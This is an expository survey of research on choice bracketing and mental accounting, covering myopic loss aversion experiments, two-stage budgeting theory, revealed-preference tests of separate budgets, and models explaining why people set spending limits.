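Most linked choices come one after another. *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) reports the standard experiment on such choices. For each of nine rounds, subjects decided how much of a sum of money to bet. A bet had a one-third chance of earning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group decided and learned the outcome every round. The other group decided for three rounds at a time, learned the three outcomes together, and bet more.

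Loss aversion can explain the difference. Consider someone to whom a loss of $1 matters as much as a gain of $1.50. She values a single $100 bet with a one-in-three chance of winning $250 at 250/3 − 1.5 × 200/3, or about −17, so she turns it down. Three such bets together lose money only if all three fail, which happens in 8 cases out of 27. Weighted by probability, the gains come to about $139 and the losses to about $89, so she values the three bets at 139 − 1.5 × 89, or about +6, and accepts. Economists call this combination of loss aversion and a short horizon "myopic loss aversion." In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler used it to explain the equity premium puzzle, which is that shares have earned more relative to bonds than ordinary caution about risk seems to justify.

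The bets in this experiment are unlike ordinary investments, and in 2017 John Beshears and colleagues found no effect when they made the returns more realistic, although they paid their participants more than $200,000. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, tested this again with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria, using a design that separated the effects of each change. They found myopic loss aversion in every condition, including one with returns of +25% and −10%. The effect was smaller in some of the realistic conditions, and they suspected that earlier studies had too few participants to detect it. Their large sample and consistent results make this the best evidence so far that the effect is real, if often modest.

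Experience does not seem to remove narrow framing. Schwaiger and colleagues cite several studies that found the same pattern in professional traders, including a field experiment by Larson and colleagues that observed traders in their daily work. Trading among investors does not remove it either. *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found that risky assets sold for more when participants received news less often and had fewer chances to change their portfolios.

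Most experiments changed the frequency of news and the frequency of decisions together, so it was unclear for a long time which was responsible for the effect. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two large studies that varied them separately and found that the frequency of decisions was responsible. This fits a bracketing explanation, because people who have to decide for three rounds at once have to consider the rounds together. The experiments count against fully broad bracketing, in which grouping the rounds should make little difference. But because they all compare group averages, they do not show how many people isolate the rounds or how completely.

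### A constant weight or a mixture

Ellis and Freeman concluded that economists should model a population as a mixture of narrow and broad bracketers, not as copies of an average person with a fixed α. In the sharing experiment, for example, both groups cared about equality but divided the money differently. In one part of a decision, subjects had $16 to divide between two strangers. The narrow bracketers split it almost evenly, $8.25 to $7.75. The broad bracketers all gave $14 to the first stranger and $2 to the second, and in the other part they gave nothing to the first and $12 to the second, so each ended up with $14. The subjects' average split of the $16 was $9.20 to $6.80, which describes neither group and makes the subjects seem only mildly concerned with equality.

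Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, also left out the constant weight, but for partly theoretical reasons. Expected utility theory relies on the independence axiom, according to which someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after mixing both with the same third lottery. Zhang weakened this axiom for people who face risks from two sources. His Weak Independence axiom requires it to hold within one source while the risk in the other stays fixed, and requires more only where the person does not bracket narrowly. A further axiom, Correlation Neglect, says that she ignores any tendency of the two risks to turn out well or badly together. With some standard conditions, these axioms leave only a few ways to evaluate a pair of risks P_1 and P_2. A fully narrow bracketer uses

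V = w(CE_1(P_1), CE_2(P_2)),

where CE stands for certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she likes exactly as much as the risk. She converts each risk into a sure amount separately and then uses w to evaluate the two amounts together. Another possibility is that she converts only one of the risks, such as tomorrow's, and evaluates today's by ordinary expected utility. Zhang also showed what changes when people do notice correlations.

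None of these forms is a weighted average of narrow and broad bracketing. Zhang defended the omission by citing the small number of partial bracketers in Ellis and Freeman's experiments, and by arguing that evaluating options both ways and averaging the results takes more work than using either way alone. The second argument is convincing if people bracket narrowly to save effort, but weaker if they do so for some other reason, such as enjoying each win by itself.

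The mixture may also exist within a single person. In the shopping experiment, 20 subjects made exactly the broad choices in one two-part decision and 23 did in the other, but only 12 did in both, while 19 did in just one. Some of these 19 may have learned between decisions, as subjects did slightly better in the second one they faced. Alex Imas found in 2016 that gamblers tend to consider a paper loss together with their next bet, but not a realised loss. If this is typical, how a person brackets depends partly on the situation, and her average α over many decisions need not describe any one of them.

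It is less clear whether someone who isolates gambles also keeps strict budgets for food and clothes. Ellis and Freeman's subjects each took part in only one experiment, so the results can't answer this question. Koch and Nafziger addressed it more directly by studying how three behaviors are related: keeping mental budgets, ignoring money already received, and choosing the dominated pair of gambles.

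The laboratory results make it more plausible that the SNAP households are a mixture too, but they do not establish it. The subjects had no way to move tokens between parts, while a household can move its money and may be more or less reluctant to do so. The two possibilities also need different theories. A person with a constant α maximises one function of her choices, though it depends on which part each item came from as well as on the totals. A theory of a person who isolates some choices and combines others would also have to specify when she does each.

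## When do separate budgets add up to one utility function?

A household that divides its income into budgets may still be maximising a single utility function. Economists worked out conditions for this in the 1950s, well before Thaler wrote about mental accounts. Recent work has extended those conditions to people who divide their income badly.

### Splitting the income first

Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, described a consumer who first divides her income among "branches" such as food and clothing, with all prices in view. She then spends each allotment as well as she can within its branch and pays no attention to the others. Strotz argued that this procedure makes sense if her utility has the form of a tree,

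U = U[V^A(food items), …, V^M(clothing items)],

where each V measures the satisfaction she gets from one branch. Economists call this weak separability. It means, for example, that the amount of bread she would give up for a piece of cheese does not depend on how many coats she owns. Ski boots and holidays are a likely exception, since how much she wants boots rather than sandals depends on where she is going.

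Strotz's procedure combines two tasks. Much of the later discussion confused them, as Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) pointed out in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*. The first task is to spend a given food budget well. Weak separability is necessary and sufficient for doing this knowing only the budget and the prices of food. The second is to set the budgets. A consumer can always do this by solving the whole problem at once and calling what she spends on food her food budget, but that saves her no work. Budgeting saves work only if she can divide her income using a single "price of food" and a single "price of clothing" instead of hundreds of separate prices.

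Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, showed that weak separability does not guarantee that such price indices exist. Consider a household that lives on rice when it is poor and adds meat as it gets richer. If rice doubles in price, food becomes much more expensive for a household with a small food budget but only slightly more expensive for one with a large budget. The household therefore can't use the price of food to set its food budget, because that price depends on the budget.

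Gorman found two cases in which, given weak separability, a household can divide its income among branches using one price index for each. In the first, each branch is homothetic, so doubling the food budget doubles the purchases of every food, and the same index suits budgets of any size. In the second, the satisfactions from the branches add up, and each is the sum of a term that depends on the branch's budget divided by a price index and a term that depends on prices alone. The second term does not change what an extra dollar is worth, so the household can ignore it when dividing its income. Strotz accepted that his original argument needed repair and published a correction, *The Utility Tree* (1959), in the same issue of the journal as Gorman's paper. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970) devised an explicit procedure for setting the budgets, which is consistent only if utility separates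 into homothetic parts. Gorman had also excluded the case of just two groups, which Blackorby and Russell (1996) brought under his theorem in *Two-stage budgeting*.

Suppose a household has $120 and its utility is √F + √C, where F = √(bread × cheese) is the quantity of food and C is the quantity of clothes. Bread costs $1, and cheese and clothes cost $4 each. One unit of food costs at least 2√(1 × 4) = $4, the same as a unit of clothes, and the best division is $60 for food and $60 for clothes. If the price of cheese rises to $16, a unit of food costs $8, and the best division is $40 for food and $80 for clothes. To find this division, the household needs to know only that food now costs $8 a unit, not which food's price rose.

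A mental accountant with the same tastes might keep to budgets of $60 for food and $60 for clothes. She would still divide her food money correctly between bread and cheese, but her last dollar of clothes would give her about 41% more utility than her last dollar of food. If she had divided her money between food and clothes correctly too, she could have been equally well off with about $3.40 less.

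### A marginal value of money for each account

Blow and Crawford call their first model of such a person pure mental accounting. The shopper has one utility function but a separate spending limit for each account, and a last account for petty cash holds whatever is left. Researchers see only prices and purchases, not the sizes of the accounts or which goods belong to each.

Her purchases fit the model if it is possible to sort the goods into M groups and find numbers U_t and positive numbers λ_t^m such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

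U_s ≤ U_t + Σ_m λ_t^m p_t^m · (q_s^m − q_t^m).

Here U_t is her utility in period t, and p_t^m and q_t^m are the prices and quantities of the goods in account m. λ_t^m is the marginal value of money in that account, or the "shadow price" of its limit. p_t^m · (q_s^m − q_t^m) is the extra money she would have needed in account m in period t to buy that account's goods from period s. The right-hand side therefore estimates her utility from period s's goods by valuing each account's extra money at its marginal value in period t. Because each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, this estimate can be too high but never too low.

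With one account there is one λ in each period, and by a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 the inequality is then equivalent to GARP. The shopper who bought films and meals shows what several accounts add. Divide all his sums by ten, so that prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1). His budgets of 2 and 8, then 8 and 2, buy (2, 4) and then (4, 2), and either bundle would have cost 2 less in the other month. With a single λ per month, the inequality requires

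U_2 ≤ U_1 − 2λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 2λ_2,

so each month would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. With two accounts, a and b, it requires

U_2 ≤ U_1 + 2λ_1^a − 4λ_1^b and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 4λ_2^a + 2λ_2^b.

Many numbers satisfy these conditions. For example, if he was equally well off in both months, money in the account holding 2 must have been worth at least twice as much to him, at the margin, as money in the account holding 8.

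The model could not fail in this example because every good has its own account. Each λ therefore multiplies a single price, and a researcher can set it to one divided by that price. Every good then has an effective price of 1 in every period, so the inequality holds for any purchases if U_t is the number of units the shopper bought in period t.

For numbers of accounts in between, a researcher has to search for a grouping that works. Ten goods can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twelve in 4,213,597. For longer lists, Blow and Crawford propose starting from a sensible grouping and moving one good at a time, keeping a new grouping if the purchases still pass and random purchases would be less likely to pass. With so many groupings to try, a pass means little unless the accounts are ones a shopper might plausibly keep, and Blow and Crawford warn against grouping very different goods together.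 Their tests also assume that the shopper balances every account over the same period as the data. Someone with a weekly food budget and a monthly clothes budget could fail for that reason alone. Blow and Crawford have not yet tried the tests on real purchases.

The model also assumes that the shopper moves no money between accounts after setting their sizes, so the marginal value of money can differ between accounts by any amount. A household with partly enforced budgets would move money once the difference between two accounts exceeded the transfer cost. This would limit how far its marginal values could differ and make a model of its behaviour easier to refute, but Blow and Crawford's conditions include no such limit.

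### Separable accounts, labels and optimal budgets

In pure mental accounting, goods in different accounts can still affect each other. A shopper with a large holiday budget may spend her clothes budget on ski boots instead of sandals. In a stricter version, the accounts are also separable in Strotz's sense, so her purchases need only satisfy GARP within each account separately. A couple in which one partner buys all the food and the other all the clothes would behave like this if each had consistent tastes. Purchases that pass this test also pass the test for pure mental accounting.

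Labelled income needs a different condition because a label like that of the Winter Fuel Payment sets a minimum instead of a maximum. For a pensioner who receives x^A, where A stands for heating, the condition becomes

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t · (q_s − q_t) − μ_t p_t^A · (q_s^A − q_t^A).

The multiplier μ_t is what she would gain, per pound, from permission to spend less on heating. It can be positive only if she spends exactly x^A. Her last pound of heating is worth λ_t − μ_t, while a pound of anything else is worth λ_t. If μ_t were 40% of λ_t, she would get 60 pence of value from her last pound of heating. The preprint puts a plus sign before the last term, but a spending minimum implies a minus sign, since someone who buys more heating than she would like gets less from the last pound.

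Blow and Crawford compare these models with two in which the shopper divides her income optimally, one for each of Gorman's two cases. If the groups are homothetic, a researcher can treat each one as a single good, with the satisfaction it brings as the quantity and 1/λ as the price of another unit of satisfaction. Purchases of these composite goods also have to satisfy GARP. If satisfaction is additive across groups, each group has to satisfy its own inequality, with the same λ for every group. Purchases in both models also pass the test for separable accounts, so a researcher cannot identify a mental accountant just by showing that her purchases are consistent within each account. The researcher has to examine how she divides her income among the accounts.

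### How the budgets respond to prices and income

The shopper with the films and meals went wrong because his budgets moved in the wrong direction. The table below keeps his prices and income the same and changes only his budgets.

| Budgets, first month then second | Purchases | Cost of each bundle in the other month | One utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2, then 2 and 8 | (8, 1), then (1, 8) | 17 | Yes, for close substitutes |
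| 5 and 5, then 5 and 5 | (5, 2.5), then (2.5, 5) | 12.5 | Yes, Cobb-Douglas |
| 3.33 and 6.67, then 6.67 and 3.33 | (3.33, 3.33) both times | 10 | Yes, for goods used in fixed proportions |
| 2 and 8, then 8 and 2 | (2, 4), then (4, 2) | 8 | No |

With constant budgets of 5 and 5, he couldn't have afforded either month's bundle in the other month, so his choices don't conflict. A consumer with the utility function √(x_1 x_2) would buy exactly the same bundles. This is a simple case of the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the quantities and leads a consumer to spend a constant share of her income on each good.

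The budgets in the first row move as far as those in the last, but towards the cheaper good. Formulas in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) show that a consumer with an elasticity of substitution of 3 would spend her money this way. The elasticity measures how readily she swaps one good for another when their relative price changes. In the third row the budgets move towards the more expensive good by just enough to keep the quantities the same, as they would for someone buying left and right shoes. In this example, if the budgets move any further in that direction, he buys more of each good in the month when it is expensive, and no single utility function fits.

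Separate budgets can therefore be coherent. A person who never compares one account with another can buy exactly what a textbook consumer would, as long as the limit on each account changes with prices and income in the right way.

A budget fixed in dollars can fail this test when prices and incomes rise. Suppose food and other goods both cost $1 a unit, and someone with $10 budgets $5 for food and spends the rest on other goods. She buys five units of each. Years later she has $20, food costs $1.25 and other goods cost $2.50, but she still budgets $5 for food. She buys four units of food and six of other goods, even though she could have bought five of each for $18.75. In the first year she chose five of each when four of food and six of other goods would also have cost $10. If she had raised her food budget to $10, still half her income, her choices would have been consistent.

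How people revise their budgets is hard to observe. The standard theory assumes that consumers can move money freely between budgets and always spend what they planned. Pretnar, Olivola and Montgomery (2021), in *Two-stage Budgeting with Bounded Rationality*, dropped both assumptions in a model where people review only some of their budgets each week and find out what they need after setting them. They fitted the model to the weekly spending of low-income customers who used prepaid debit cards from a large North American bank. Some customers came close to full rationality as the model defines it and others were far from it, but this was unrelated to their incomes or savings rates. Bank records show payments but not budgets, so these results depend heavily on the model. Its simulations also suggested that many customers would be worse off if they revised every budget every week, because they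 would use the revisions to justify spending more.

### Fixed shares and a sum of logarithms

Constant shares produce a single utility function even when each account contains many goods. Suppose account k always receives a share β_k of total income B, and spends it to maximise its own utility function u_k. If every u_k is homothetic, the accounts together buy what one consumer would buy if she maximised

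β_1 ln u_1(x_1) + β_2 ln u_2(x_2) + … + β_m ln u_m(x_m)

subject to a single budget of B, where x_k is the bundle that account k receives. David Gale and Edmund Eisenberg studied a problem of this form in 1959, when they were looking for a way to combine probability forecasts, and Eisenberg proved the general result in 1961.

The proof uses the fact that, for a homothetic account, u_k can be scaled so that doubling the budget doubles utility. If E_k(p) is the cost of one unit of that utility at prices p, a budget of b_k buys b_k / E_k(p) units. The logarithm of this is ln b_k − ln E_k(p), so prices enter only through a term that the consumer can't change by dividing her income differently. She therefore maximises the sum of β_k ln b_k with the budgets adding up to B, and the solution is b_k = β_k B. These shares are the same at all prices. If each account buys only one good, the sum of logarithms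 is the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas function.

Unlike Blow and Crawford's accounts, these budgets can cover the same goods. For example, both the food budget and the gift budget might pay for flour. The proof also applies to separate people with their own incomes, the case Sandomirskiy and Ushchev study, and to a committee of subagents inside one agent.

If an account is not homothetic, like the one that buys rice first and meat later, the result can fail as total income changes. Michael Jerison showed in 1984 that homotheticity is necessary when the division of income is fixed. The shares also have to stay constant, because they are the weights in the utility function. In the month when the shopper with the films and meals moves from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2, his weights change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2, as if his preferences had changed. A much older and stricter idea of a representative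 consumer, also due to Gorman, requires preferences that do not depend on how income is divided. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev remark that such a consumer almost never exists.

Even when one utility function fits a person's purchases, it may not be the right guide to how well off she is. The mental accountant who kept spending $60 on food and $60 on clothes buys exactly what someone with the utility function ½ ln F + ½ ln C would buy. Her purchases satisfy both GARP and the stricter test for optimal budgets with homothetic groups, but by her actual tastes she still wastes about $3.40. Consistency tests can show that a person acts as if she maximised some utility function, but not that the function represents her actual tastes.

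Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example with separate people in which the error is larger. Buyers in a market together spend $1 on one good and $2 on another at any prices, as a single Cobb-Douglas consumer would. A new tariff raises the price of the first good from $1 to $32 and lowers the price of the second from $64 to $32. This would leave the single consumer worse off by the equivalent of $1.50. But the same purchases could come from two people, one who wants only the first good and one who wants only the second. The second person gains the equivalent of $2, and the first loses slightly less than $1. A researcher who relied on the fitted utility function would conclude that the tariff did harm, although the gains exceeded the losses.

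### When narrow and broad bracketing agree

Narrow bracketing is harmless only under much stricter conditions. *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021) considers a person who picks a bundle X from one set of options and Y from another, and who cares only about the total, X + Y.

Let M(X) be the most she would pay for X. Their first proposition states that, given some continuity, narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices exactly when

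M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y)

for all X and Y. To see why, suppose that a left glove and a right glove are worth $1 each to her but $20 as a pair. If a shop offers them separately at $2 each, a narrow bracketer refuses both, while a broad bracketer buys both. If two coats are worth $100 each alone but only $120 together, the mistake goes the other way, and a narrow bracketer will pay $80 twice.

For ordinary goods, this condition means that utility is linear, so the tenth apple is worth as much as the first. Additive separability, the property in Gorman's second way out, is much weaker. It allows each extra apple to be worth less than the last, as long as an apple's value doesn't depend on the number of coats. The linearity requirement is less demanding when the decisions concern different things. If one decision is about work and money and the other is about food and money, utility can be curved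 in work and food and must be linear only in money. The marginal value of money is then constant, so nothing she does in one decision can change what a dollar is worth in the other.

The burden of work is rarely linear in the amount done, because people get tired, and Fallucchi and Kaufmann used this to test for narrow bracketing. They paid online workers to decode sequences of letters and asked one group how much more money they would need to decode 30 sequences instead of 15. These workers asked for $2.88 on average. A second group faced the same totals, but was told that 15 sequences were compulsory and asked how much they would need to do 15 more. They asked for only $2.07, apparently because they thought of the extra sequences as the first 15 and not the second. A third group, with no compulsory sequences, asked for $2.31 to do 15. That is closer to the second group's answer than to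 the first's, as narrow bracketing predicts, even though the second group only had to add 15 and 15 to see the total.

For risks to wealth, Fallucchi and Kaufmann concluded that a person whose narrow and broad choices always agree must have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that her attitude to a gamble does not depend on how rich she is. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker had already shown that narrow bracketing costs such a person nothing. If a measures her risk aversion, the sure amount she likes as much as a gamble X is

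CE(X) = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes. When two gambles are independent, the average of the product e^(−aX) e^(−aY) is the product of the averages, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. The value of both gambles together is therefore the sum of their separate values.

The result about CARA is correct only for independent risks. Take a = 0.002 and a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. It is worth about $9.54 to her, and two such gambles on separate coins are worth about $19.07. If both depend on the same toss, they amount to a single gamble that wins $300 or loses $200, which is worth about −$10. She would accept both if she judged them one at a time but refuse them if she judged them together. Fallucchi and Kaufmann's proof adds up gambles that depend on each other, which would rule out CARA as well. As Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) point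 out in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, valuing risks by their average is the only method that is additive for all risks, dependent or not, so the person would have to be indifferent to risk. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) includes a proof of the same fact.

CARA also rules out the popular answer to Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles, which was to take a sure gain of $240 in the first decision and gamble to avoid a sure loss of $750 in the second. Adding $1,000 to every outcome of the second decision turns it into a choice between a sure $250 and a 25% chance of $1,000, which is the same gamble as in the first. Under CARA, a person's attitude to gambles does not depend on her wealth, so if she prefers a sure $240 to that gamble, she must also prefer a sure $250 and would therefore accept the sure loss in the second decision.

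Mu and colleagues extended the result beyond expected utility, to people who value a gamble at a weighted average of CARA values with different degrees of risk aversion. They also considered a firm whose employees choose among independent risks without consulting each other. The firm can be certain of avoiding a dominated combination only if all the employees value risks by the same rule of this kind. Employees with different CARA preferences can together choose a dominated combination, and the same is true of separate accounts. If someone is cautious in one account and takes the sure $240, but is bold in another and gambles on the loss, the two choices form the dominated pair, even though each account can be consistent on its own.

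## Why would an agent give itself budgets?

Economists have proposed two main reasons why a person would set herself a budget, even though one that stays fixed when prices change can waste her money. The first is self-control. She expects to overspend later, so she limits her spending in advance to stop herself from moving money between categories too readily. The second is limited attention. Once she has fixed the total for a category, she no longer has to compare every purchase with everything else she could buy. She would gladly move money between categories, but she doesn't think about whether she should.

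### A planner and a series of doers

A year before he described the utility tree, Robert Strotz asked why people restrict their own future choices. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) recounts some of Strotz's examples, such as savers who join Christmas clubs despite their low returns and academics who have nine months' salary paid over twelve. Someone who ranked her options the same way all her life would gain nothing from these arrangements. Strotz argued that people give extra weight to the present, know they will do so again, and restrict themselves while the temptation is still distant.

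In 1981 Thaler and Shefrin built on this idea in what Shefrin calls the first formal economic model of a person with two systems. In the model, a farsighted planner cares about the person's whole life, while a series of doers, one for each period, care only about their own period's pleasure. Thaler and Shefrin compared the planner to the owner of a firm who has to rely on a manager with other interests. The owner can change the manager's incentives or limit the manager's decisions. The planner can likewise make overspending feel worse, which takes willpower, or set a rule that forbids some purchases. A budget is such a rule. It takes less willpower than resisting each purchase separately, but it also stops purchases that the planner would have approved of.

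Their behavioural life-cycle hypothesis of 1988 applied this to saving. In the ordinary life-cycle theory, a person bases her spending on her total lifetime wealth, whatever form it takes. Shefrin and Thaler divided that wealth into three mental accounts: current income, assets she already owns, and future income. Current income tempts the doer most and future income least, so people spend most of an extra dollar of current income and almost none of an extra dollar of future income. If an employer moved $100 a month from a worker's pay into her pension, she would cut her spending by nearly that much, even though she was no poorer.

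This explains why someone might want to protect her savings, but not why she would have one limit for clothes and another for restaurants. The planner and the doer agree about what is worth buying but disagree about how much to spend this month, so the planner could require the doer to save a certain amount and let him spend the rest as he liked.

### Commitment against flexibility

Galperti (2019), in *A theory of personal budgeting*, worked out when limits on single goods are useful as well. His consumer, Ann, divides an income of 1 between two goods, c_1 and c_2, and savings, s. The self who makes her plans values the result at

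θu(c_1, c_2; r_1, r_2) + v(s),

while the self who does the shopping values it at

θu(c_1, c_2; r_1, r_2) + βv(s).

Here u is the pleasure she gets from the goods and v is the value of her savings. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures her present bias, which is stronger when β is lower. Her tastes vary, so θ measures how much she wants to spend now overall, and r_1 and r_2 measure how much she wants each good. Before she knows these tastes, the planning self sets a minimum for savings and, if she likes, a cap on each good. The shopping self then learns the tastes and chooses within the limits.

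If the planning self knew the tastes in advance, she would set the minimum at the amount she wanted to save. The shopping self would then divide the rest as the planning self wished, because they agree about u. When the planning self doesn't know the tastes, a minimum that suits an ordinary week is too strict for a week in which spending more is worthwhile, so she has to give up some flexibility to get more commitment.

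Galperti showed that if she is unsure only about θ, a savings minimum is enough, under mild conditions on the probabilities. This extends a result that Amador and colleagues published in 2006 for a single good. A cap on clothes would make the shopping self buy a worse mixture of goods, which has the same effect as wasting money. The result changes when she is unsure which goods she will want. In Galperti's example, Ann likes shopping for clothes with her friend Becky and trying new restaurants with her friend Cindy, and she enjoys both activities even more when she goes out with both friends.

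For example, suppose Ann has $100 a week and her utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of clothes, meals and savings. The weight is 2 for whatever she is keen on that week and 1 for everything else, and β is 0.8. She sees both friends in half of the weeks and each friend alone in a quarter. In a week with Becky, her planning self wants her to spend $50 on clothes and $25 on meals and save $25. Without budgets, she spends $52.63 on clothes and $26.32 on meals and saves $21.05. In a week with both friends, her planning self wants her to spend $40 on clothes and $40 on meals and save $20, but she saves only $16.67.

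If Ann could set only a savings minimum, the best one would be $22.22, which is too low for weeks with one friend and too high for weeks with both. She does better with a minimum of $20 and a cap of $50 on each good. In weeks with both friends, the minimum makes her save the right amount and the caps don't bind. In a week with only Becky, the cap keeps her from spending another $2.63 on clothes. She spends $1.46 of it on meals and saves the other $1.17.

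The shopping self could have spent the whole $2.63 on meals, but each extra dollar of meals is worth less to her than the one before, so after a while she would rather save. The cap works by making overspending less enjoyable. It does little harm when it shifts only a small sum between clothes and meals, because her last dollar of each was worth the same to her before the cap. An extra dollar of savings matters more to her planning self, because she was saving too little.

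In this example, present bias costs Ann the equivalent of 41 cents a week if she sets no limits. The best savings minimum on its own reduces this to 18 cents, and the lower minimum with two caps reduces it to 14, so most of the benefit comes from protecting her savings.

Now suppose her bias is much stronger, with β at 0.5. The best plan is again a savings minimum of $22.22, but this time adding a cap would do harm. In a week with Becky she would save only $14.29 if she were free to choose, so she never saves more than the minimum. A $50 cap on clothes would only shift $1.85 of her spending from clothes to meals. Galperti proved that, in his model, every best plan includes caps on particular goods if present bias is weak enough, and the best plan is a savings minimum alone if it is strong enough. In some cases, caps alone are enough.

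So in this theory only mildly impatient people budget by category. A 2011 survey by Antonides and colleagues fits the prediction, since people with a long-term outlook were more likely to use budgets than people with a short-term one. A simpler explanation is that very impatient people can't keep to a budget and know it. Galperti replied that they would not benefit from a budget even if they could keep to it, and that someone who underestimates her bias may be more likely to set budgets. That is true in the model, but the survey results are consistent with both explanations, and the survey did not measure how strict the budgets were.

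The theory also explains why people set budgets for harmless things. Heath and Soll found budgets for sports tickets and blue jeans, and Thaler found them for housing, food and even charitable giving. In Galperti's model all goods are equally tempting, and budgets depend on the agent's uncertainty about which good she will want most. In a draft of the same paper, Galperti (2016) objected to the alternative explanation that people limit whatever tempts them, because it fits any budget if one assumes that its owner finds the good tempting.

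Galperti's result covers only savings minimums and spending caps, because the best possible plan is very hard to find when there are several goods. It also assumes that Ann keeps to her limits, and getting her to do so is a separate problem. The result requires a cap to raise savings fast enough relative to the extra spending it causes on other goods, but it doesn't require the goods to have separate effects on utility.

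### Fixing a total to save attention

A person with perfect self-control might still set budgets if she had little time to think. Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, start with someone who buys quantities y_1 and y_2 of two goods, such as plays and films, at a price of 1 each. Her utility is

(a + e_1)y_1 + (a + e_2)y_2 − y_1²/2 − y_2²/2 − γy_1y_2 − (y_1 + y_2).

Her usual taste for both goods is a, and e_1 and e_2 are independent changes in taste, each with a variance of 1. The last term is what the money would have been worth to her elsewhere. The number γ is positive if the goods are substitutes and negative if they are complements. Before buying, she can find out just one thing: her taste for plays, her taste for films, the difference between the two, or their sum. What she doesn't find out costs her, on average, a quarter of

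Var(e_1 − e_2)/(1 − γ) + Var(e_1 + e_2)/(1 + γ),

where each variance is the uncertainty that remains after she has thought.

If the goods are substitutes, 1 − γ is the smaller divisor, so she loses more by misjudging the difference than by misjudging the sum. At γ = 0.5, the loss is three times as large. She therefore thinks about whether she would prefer a play or a film, and not about whether this is a good month for going out. Her total spending is then 2(a − 1)/(1 + γ), which does not depend on either change in taste. If a is 4 and γ is 0.5, she always spends 4. When her taste for plays is one unit above her taste for films, she buys three plays and one film. When both become more appealing by one unit, she still buys two of each, although with full attention she would have bought about 2.7 of each.

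When two goods are complements, she instead thinks about how much to buy altogether and always buys them in equal amounts. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that this explains why some employees divide their pension contributions equally among the available funds.

In their full model, a person can learn as much as she likes about any combination of tastes, but attention lowers her payoff at a rate λ. She learns first about the combination that would hurt her most to misjudge. In one of their examples, four goods form two categories, and goods in the same category are closer substitutes. When λ is 1 or more, she learns nothing about her tastes and always buys the same quantities. When λ is between 0.5 and 1, she compares the goods within each category, and each category has a fixed budget. When λ is below 0.5, she also moves money between the categories, but less than she would if λ were zero.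 She reconsiders her total spending only when λ is below 0.25.

A person with an attention cost of 0.4 has what Kőszegi and Matějka call a soft budget. To an observer, she would look like someone with a moderate transfer cost, because she moves some money between categories but not enough. But she isn't reluctant to move it, and would do so at once if a friend pointed out a better use.

The model also predicts which goods share a budget. A French dinner is a closer substitute for a Chinese dinner than for a film, so the two dinners belong in the same budget. The model also predicts whether a person will limit her spending or the quantity she buys. If she fixes her spending, she buys about 1% less for each 1% increase in price, whereas if she fixes the quantity, she doesn't respond to the price at all. With a single good, a spending limit is better if she would ideally cut her purchases by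 more than 0.5% for each 1% increase. Someone rich in money but short of time might therefore allow herself two nights out a month, whatever they cost.

### Decisions made with different things in mind

Kőszegi and Matějka's consumer ignores many facts, but she uses whatever she knows in all her decisions. *A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (Lian, 2020) drops this assumption. When Lian's consumer buys food, she knows its price but has only a vague idea of the price of petrol, perhaps because she has forgotten it or it doesn't come to mind. The reverse is true when she buys petrol. Lian treats her as a team of selves, one for each purchase. Unlike the planner and the doers, these selves all want the same thing, but they can't share everything they know.

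Suppose that the price of food rises. A textbook consumer would cut back a little on everything, petrol included, in order to protect her food. Lian's consumer does not have the food price clearly in mind at the petrol station, so she cuts back less there. When she buys food, she takes into account that other purchases won't make up the difference, and she cuts her food more. The result looks like a food budget, though she never set one. Lian showed that her response to a good's own price is a weighted average,

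response = ω × (response under a fixed budget) + (1 − ω) × (textbook response).

If a 1% price rise would reduce her purchases by 1% under a fixed budget and by 0.4% in the textbook model, and ω is one half, she buys 0.7% less.

The weight ω is higher for goods that take up a large share of the consumer's spending, and it falls to zero for a good on which she spends almost nothing. It is also higher if she has a poor memory for other prices or saves little, because savings could otherwise absorb the change. These predictions are testable, and the first is rather surprising, since one might expect people to think hardest about their largest expenses. Lian's consumer is also right on average. She reacts wrongly to temporary price changes but not to lasting differences, so her mistakes should be hard to find in data that cover long periods.

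A budget may also be out of date because nobody has reviewed it recently, which Pretnar and colleagues attribute to the mental effort a review takes. The consumer in their model also keeps track of how far she went over a budget. She may then cut the next budget to make up for the overspending, or raise it because she dislikes exceeding it. They therefore warn that budgeting apps could backfire. If a user gets an alert about every limit she is close to breaking, she may set higher limits and so save less.

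Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) concerns calculation rather than memory or review. Someone deciding on 40 possible purchases faces more than a trillion combinations if each purchase affects the value of the others, but only 40 separate questions if none does. Camara turned this contrast into a theorem about risky choices with many components. He assumed that a person's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility and are tractable, meaning that the time needed to work them out grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. He also assumed a somewhat stronger version of the P ≠ NP conjecture, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Under these assumptions, the person's choices must look like some form of choice bracketing. If the person's utility function treats all the components alike, it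 must be a sum of separate terms, one for each component.

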